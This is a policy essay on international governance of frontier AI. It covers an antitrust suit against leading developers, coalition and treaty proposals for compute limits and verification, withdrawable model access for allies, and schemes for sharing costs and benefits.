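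The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is mostly public. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies that praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to carry it out, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

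The plaintiffs' worry is reasonable, because a limit on speed could protect the leaders' market position and save them money whether or not it improved safety. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the common rule that makes the race much safer also maximises their joint payoff, so a cartel would choose it too. American courts have been unsympathetic to rivals who defend such agreements on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

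Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. They may both be right, but about different steps. A company can let in evaluators without any agreement with its rivals, and shared safety tests are probably legally defensible. A joint limit on the pace of development would slow companies more, but it also carries much more legal risk. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop customers from suing, so a secure exemption would need legislation.

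### Developers outside the arrangements

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four developers in the table without a safety framework, did not sign it, though Mistral joined the Paris Call. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism has some force, since Amodei wants to widen the American lead before asking China for restraint.

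Chinese developers have to follow Chinese law. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for that, but criticised them for having no safety plans of their own. Chinese developers that leave safety to their government may be easier to bring into a treaty than companies that make their own policy, because Beijing could order them to comply.

These four developers release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can't recall such a model or restore safeguards that a user has removed. Companies that have made promises can lose customers to these free models, which have fewer restrictions. The models also give those companies grounds to use the conditional clauses in their promises. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, weaker security becomes acceptable once similar abilities are publicly available.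 This is sensible for theft, since a thief could download a similar model instead, but it also means that a release by the least careful developer can lead the others to relax their precautions.

Those precautions can still be useful. If an open model matches a frontier model's hacking ability nine months later, the frontier developer's restraint has given defenders nine months to fix their software. Nine months would help much less against a pathogen, because developing a vaccine, testing it and getting it to poor countries usually takes longer.

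## Proposed agreements and ways of sharing their costs

A company's promises bind only that company, so most proposals for stronger rules start with governments. These proposals differ mainly in which governments would join first. Friendly states can form a coalition faster than rivals can, but their coalition may leave out the country they most need to monitor.

### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share AI chips and chip-making equipment and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, work together against terrorists who use AI, spread AI's economic benefits and defend one another against hostile AI. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

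Such a coalition could start soon, because its first members already share secrets and control most of the chip supply. Outsiders would have a strong reason to accept its safety standards if that were the only way to buy its chips. Within each country, independent experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or withdraw the dangerous ones.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at Évian in France on 17 June. The Indian Express reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it. The leaders as a group agreed to a more limited plan. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they agreed to share data and impartial evaluations and to use common standards for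 assessing models.

Ryan objects that the coalition leaves out many of the states most exposed to AI risks. Developing countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan argues that inspectors need to go where the dangers are, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

The point about inspections matters little for most poor states, which have no frontier developer to inspect, but a great deal for China, whose developers would be outside the coalition and under pressure to catch up. Amodei would deny those developers chips to slow them down and, under his September plan, later seek narrow agreements with the Chinese government. The coalition could address much of the complaint about rule-making by giving exposed states a vote on testing standards, without sharing chips or secrets with them.

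Amodei does not specify a penalty for a member that lowers its standards, though that member would presumably lose access to the coalition's chips. Other members would find it much harder to punish the United States, which would lead the coalition and has most of its frontier developers.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Two rivals, the United States and China, would form its first Executive Council, pay its regular budget and each hold a veto.

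The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would also have to keep them in a monitored facility.

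By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips running at half speed would need about four years to reach the amount of training computation it bans. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

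One objection is that someone else would build superintelligence while the two powers waited. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that another country would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that outsiders would struggle to get the chips. American companies design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines needed to produce them.

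States that joined would get supervised access to computing power, and poorer ones would get technical help. States that refused could face import bans on their AI services and economic sanctions. If a state that refused moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, destroy its hardware. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would face the same measures if it then moved towards superintelligence.

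These measures might stop a small state, but nobody could safely seize chips from the United States or China. Inspections of suspicious sites would also need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so either power could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting their intelligence services check it. The treaty would therefore have to be self-enforcing between these two founders.

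The treaty leaves existing chips in place, which would let a cheater move quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose the milder rule so that people could keep using today's AI. This choice also limits how much the treaty would help exposed states. The treaty would reduce the risk of losing control of a future system, but it would give a hospital, for example, little protection from hackers who use current models.

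Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could be such a step. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

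Delay could also make the draft inadequate. It mostly regulates training, on the assumption that nobody has yet built a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if AI could already do much of AI research, the agreement would need more invasive controls on how people use existing models. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A treaty signed now might therefore need those controls from the start.

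### A coalition started by middle powers

Middle powers could act without waiting for the United States or China. Under one proposal, they would promise not to build superintelligence and jointly deter everyone else, including both superpowers, from building it. They have some leverage, since the Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea could withhold the advanced memory that AI chips need.

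A critic of the plan pointed out that Washington could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Amadori, one of the plan's designers, agreed and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but also thought members would need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence endangers them.

Penalties for leaving may keep members in the coalition but discourage governments from joining. Suppose that staying is worth 2 points to a member and Washington offers it 5 to leave. A penalty of more than 3 would keep it in, but a government that expected such an offer might never join. The plan also assumes that members would share the cost of American retaliation. Cost sharing might help more than penalties, because it protects members that stay as well as threatening those that leave.

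A related proposal would give many states the power to stop dangerous AI. An international organisation would run most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities. Participating states would monitor the work and could halt it, usually through shared off-switches but in extreme cases by acting alone. Exposed states would then have some control over the danger and would not have to rely on promises from those who create it.

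The more states that can act alone, however, the more likely one of them is to act by mistake. As an illustration, if each of 20 states independently had a 1% chance a year of wrongly halting the work, the chance that at least one did so would be 18%. If a halt required three states to agree, the chance of a wrongful halt would fall to about 0.1%, though a false alarm that misled every state would still cause one. An attack on a nuclear power's facility could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it unclear whether deterrence would increase or reduce the overall risk from misaligned AI.

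Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers bargain with the United States instead, because it needs their help to beat China. Bargaining is much less likely to provoke retaliation. It makes sense for a country that mainly fears being left behind, but a country that fears loss of control over AI would be helping the United States develop it faster.

### A universal body under the United Nations

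Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN would work with regional organisations and independent assessors.

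This design gives exposed states the most influence and lets both rivals join from the start. But a great power that rejects outside control of its AI can refuse to admit the inspectors, and could veto any penalty that needed the Security Council's approval. Ryan points to the non-proliferation treaty as a precedent, but the superpowers supported that treaty because it mainly restrained other states.

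Even without their consent, a UN body could still set tests, collect incident reports and train inspectors. If enough countries then refused to let untested models into their markets, developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate. At Évian, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a similar forum, which would establish accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis but would not have the power to restrict a system.

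| | Democracies | United States and China | Middle powers | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins first** | The United States and its allies | The two rivals | Willing states without a leading developer | Any UN member |
| **Who pays** | Probably each member for itself | The two founders, for the central budget | Members, who also share the cost of retaliation | Not settled |
| **Whom it checks** | Members' developers | Owners of large chip clusters, and AI researchers | Members first, and superpowers if it can | Developers of the most dangerous systems |
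| **What a defector faces** | Probable loss of chips and other benefits | Sanctions, then cyberattacks or loss of hardware | Heavy penalties, not yet specified | Loss of certification, and whatever members add |

States could combine these designs. For example, the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres while a UN body set the tests that every developer has to pass. Any agreement would have to be worth joining for states with very different stakes.

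### Access that another government can withdraw

Many US allies want access to the best American AI models, but they can lose it quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national. According to DW, the ban covered even the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone.

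When the G7 leaders met at Évian three days later, diplomats discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around a dinner, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Supporters argued that sharing technology among partners would help keep China from catching up, The National (2026) reports. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that nobody had agreed on anything.

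The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Allies responded by moving closer to the United States while trying to depend on it less. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, while the controls were in force. The European Commission also sought access to Mythos but insisted that it would not negotiate over European laws. Bitter describes G7 members other than the United States spending hundreds of billions of dollars on technological independence. Some of that spending began before June, so the ban can explain only part of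 it.

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to exert pressure. America's partners now similarly depended on American AI models. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would pay for these models if they feared a sudden shut-off.

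A simple calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose that access is worth 10 points a year to an ally, but that a sudden loss would cost it 30 because its companies and agencies have come to rely on the model. A weaker model that nobody can switch off is worth 4. If *p* is the chance of losing access in a given year, the American model is the better choice only if

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* > 4,

which requires *p* to be below 15%. (The numbers are invented.) The more an ally comes to rely on the model, the more it loses in a shut-off, and the smaller the risk it can accept.

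The American government continued to restrict access to the newest AI models after June. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was choosing which companies could use them. The government later ran a "trusted partner" programme for companies, but its membership rules were unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

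Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute, which checks American models for everyone's benefit, thus briefly needed Washington's permission to do so. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute kept some access, having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

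A threat to withdraw access can keep countries in an agreement if they know how to avoid losing it. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining. America's allies lost access in June although they had broken no rule, and they could do nothing to restore it. The Emirati official Omran Sharaf asked for partners to be included in the process so that they could apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. An agreement could list the grounds for a suspension, require notice except in emergencies and let an independent panel review the decision. These rules would limit Washington's freedom of action but make its offer of access more valuable to allies.

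### Money and help with defence

The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries replace equipment that used banned gases. An AI fund would probably have to pay for defences instead, because most poor countries have no frontier AI development to give up.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. The company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and had already included Indian agencies that protect banking, telecoms and power. But a model that finds flaws can also help attackers, so each additional user adds some risk. A hospital also gains little from a list of flaws if it cannot pay someone to fix them. Poor countries may need engineers and new equipment more than access to the best model.

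The United States has ways to pay for such help. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American export programme that will finance AI through institutions such as the World Bank and send Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use it in public services. But the programme is meant to sell American AI, and a country that builds its services on foreign models has more to lose if access ends. Using some of the same money to secure hospitals and power grids would reduce that country's exposure.

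Help with health defence is slower than providing access to an AI model, but harder to withdraw. A foreign government can cut off access to a model overnight, but it can't easily take back a laboratory or a nurse's training. Donors also benefit if a poor country stops an outbreak before it spreads. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage. That is a good reason to start this help before an agreement is complete.

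### Sharing the benefits of winning

Rivals can also promise to share what superintelligence might bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China agree that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them, because the more it already has, the less it gains from having more.

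The same reasoning can apply to unequal rivals. Suppose that each government values a share of the benefits at the square root of that share, and that the leader has an 80% chance of winning all the benefits in a race. The leader would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, because √0.64 is 0.8. The follower, with a 20% chance, would accept anything above 4%. Both would therefore rather accept a deal that gave the leader between 64% and 96% than race. If the leader's chance rose to 95%, it would want at least 90%, and the range of possible deals would shrink from 32 percentage points to less than 10. This example ignores the risk of catastrophe, which would make a deal more attractive to both. Because a leader that is almost certain of winning has little reason to share, the best time to agree is before the outcome is clear.

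*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that a winner would no longer have any reason to share. Its proposal therefore depends on a binding agreement, and it is hard to see who could enforce one against a country with superintelligence. The leader could make its promise more believable by sharing some of the benefits before it reaches superintelligence, such as access to each new model. If it stopped sharing, a follower could resume its own programme.

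### Exclusion from trade

Amodei and MIRI both propose denying advanced chips to countries outside their agreements. This could be a powerful penalty because so few companies can make the chips. It may become weaker over time because China is trying to copy every step of production, though MIRI's team considers China's progress slow.

Exclusion can also harm countries that pose little danger. A poor state that stays out because it cannot afford the monitoring, for example, would lose AI tools that might help its doctors and farmers. An agreement could avoid this by banning the sale of large chip clusters to outsiders but still letting them use narrow medical or agricultural models.

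*Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for responding to serious violations in ways that would change a major power's behaviour, and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions on China or the United States would be costly for any country that trades heavily with them. Members would have to agree in advance how to share those costs, or those that stood to lose the most trade would have a reason to overlook the violation.

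### Payments between developers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a system of payments that companies could join voluntarily. A broker would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing data, computing power or designs. It would charge them a fee, spend most of the money on alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) and exclude any company that arranged deals without its knowledge.

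Suppose two companies are worth $100 billion and $50 billion, and cooperating would raise their combined value by 2%, or $3 billion. If the broker charges $1 billion, the companies split the remaining $2 billion equally. Each gains $1 billion, which is 1% of the larger company's value and 2% of the smaller one's. They should prefer the broker if arranging the deal themselves would cost more than $1 billion in searching, legal work and checks on each other.

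Cooperation would also speed up both companies, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from that extra speed. This is a Pigouvian tax, which factories sometimes pay for their pollution. But a voluntary system can't charge more than its customers gain. If the deal raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the correct fee would be $10 billion, and nobody would pay that to share a gain of $3 billion. A lower fee would attract customers, but the broker would then cause more expected harm than it charged for.

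Kapelko warns that if the research the mechanism funds also makes AI more capable, more deals could speed up the race instead of making it safer. The broker would need protection from the competition laws that already make American developers cautious about cooperating.

Kapelko's model offers a better argument for sharing the prize. Companies in it can end up racing even when they should expect to lose money. Let *I* be the cost of building the system, *D* the loss from a disaster, *r* the probability of one and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser, which must be less than half. This destructive kind of race is possible if

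*rD* > *IS*/(1 − 2*S*).

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, any risk of disaster is enough when the winner takes everything. The risk has to exceed 5% when the loser gets 25% of the prize, and 20% when the loser gets 40%. A company that would do fairly well in second place has less reason to hurry.

### Safety work that rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and looks for similar opportunities in AI.

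They consider four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge two of the four areas of work easier to share than the others.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Ease of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems | Easier |
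| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Each side bends the rules in its own favour | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety experiments | A rival uses them to build more capable AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a weapon | The test reveals what its designers know about weapons | Harder |

Verification is easier to share because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. An inspector might check that a developer trained a model on the data it declared, rather than try to find out what data it used. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

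A rival that helps design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some forms of verification can also reveal properties of a model that even its developer did not know, so governments would still have to choose projects carefully.

Some safety techniques would also help a rival catch up. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them both safer and more useful. A leader might still share such a technique if it feared an accident by the rival more than competition from it.

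In November 2026 the United States and China planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced models, which could be the harder kind of cooperation. They could limit the risk by sharing how they run and grade tests while keeping any questions about pathogens or weapons secret. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would be an easier start, and they need one for their new channel anyway.

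### Who bears the cost of verification

Verification would burden countries in different ways. The United States and China would mostly lose secrecy, because inspectors in their data centres could learn about their chips and security. A small country with hardly any chips has less to reveal, but monitoring others would take a larger share of its budget. A monitoring programme that cost $1 billion a year would take about 0.003% of American national income but more than 0.7% of Kenya's.

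MIRI's team expects small countries to hesitate for this reason, especially early on, when there are few members to share the work and many outsiders to watch. Small countries also have fewer intelligence agencies and satellites to build on. The team proposes that large economies pay for most of the early monitoring and help poorer members with later costs. This would probably be good value for the large economies, because each country that joins leaves one fewer outsider to watch.

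But the countries that pay for monitoring may also control who sees its findings. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, while other members have no such right. An exposed state would have to trust two governments that might both prefer to conceal a violation. The treaty could let a few inspectors from exposed states join the American and Chinese teams, paid from the common budget. They would add little to the cost, but each extra inspector could leak what is inside a data centre.
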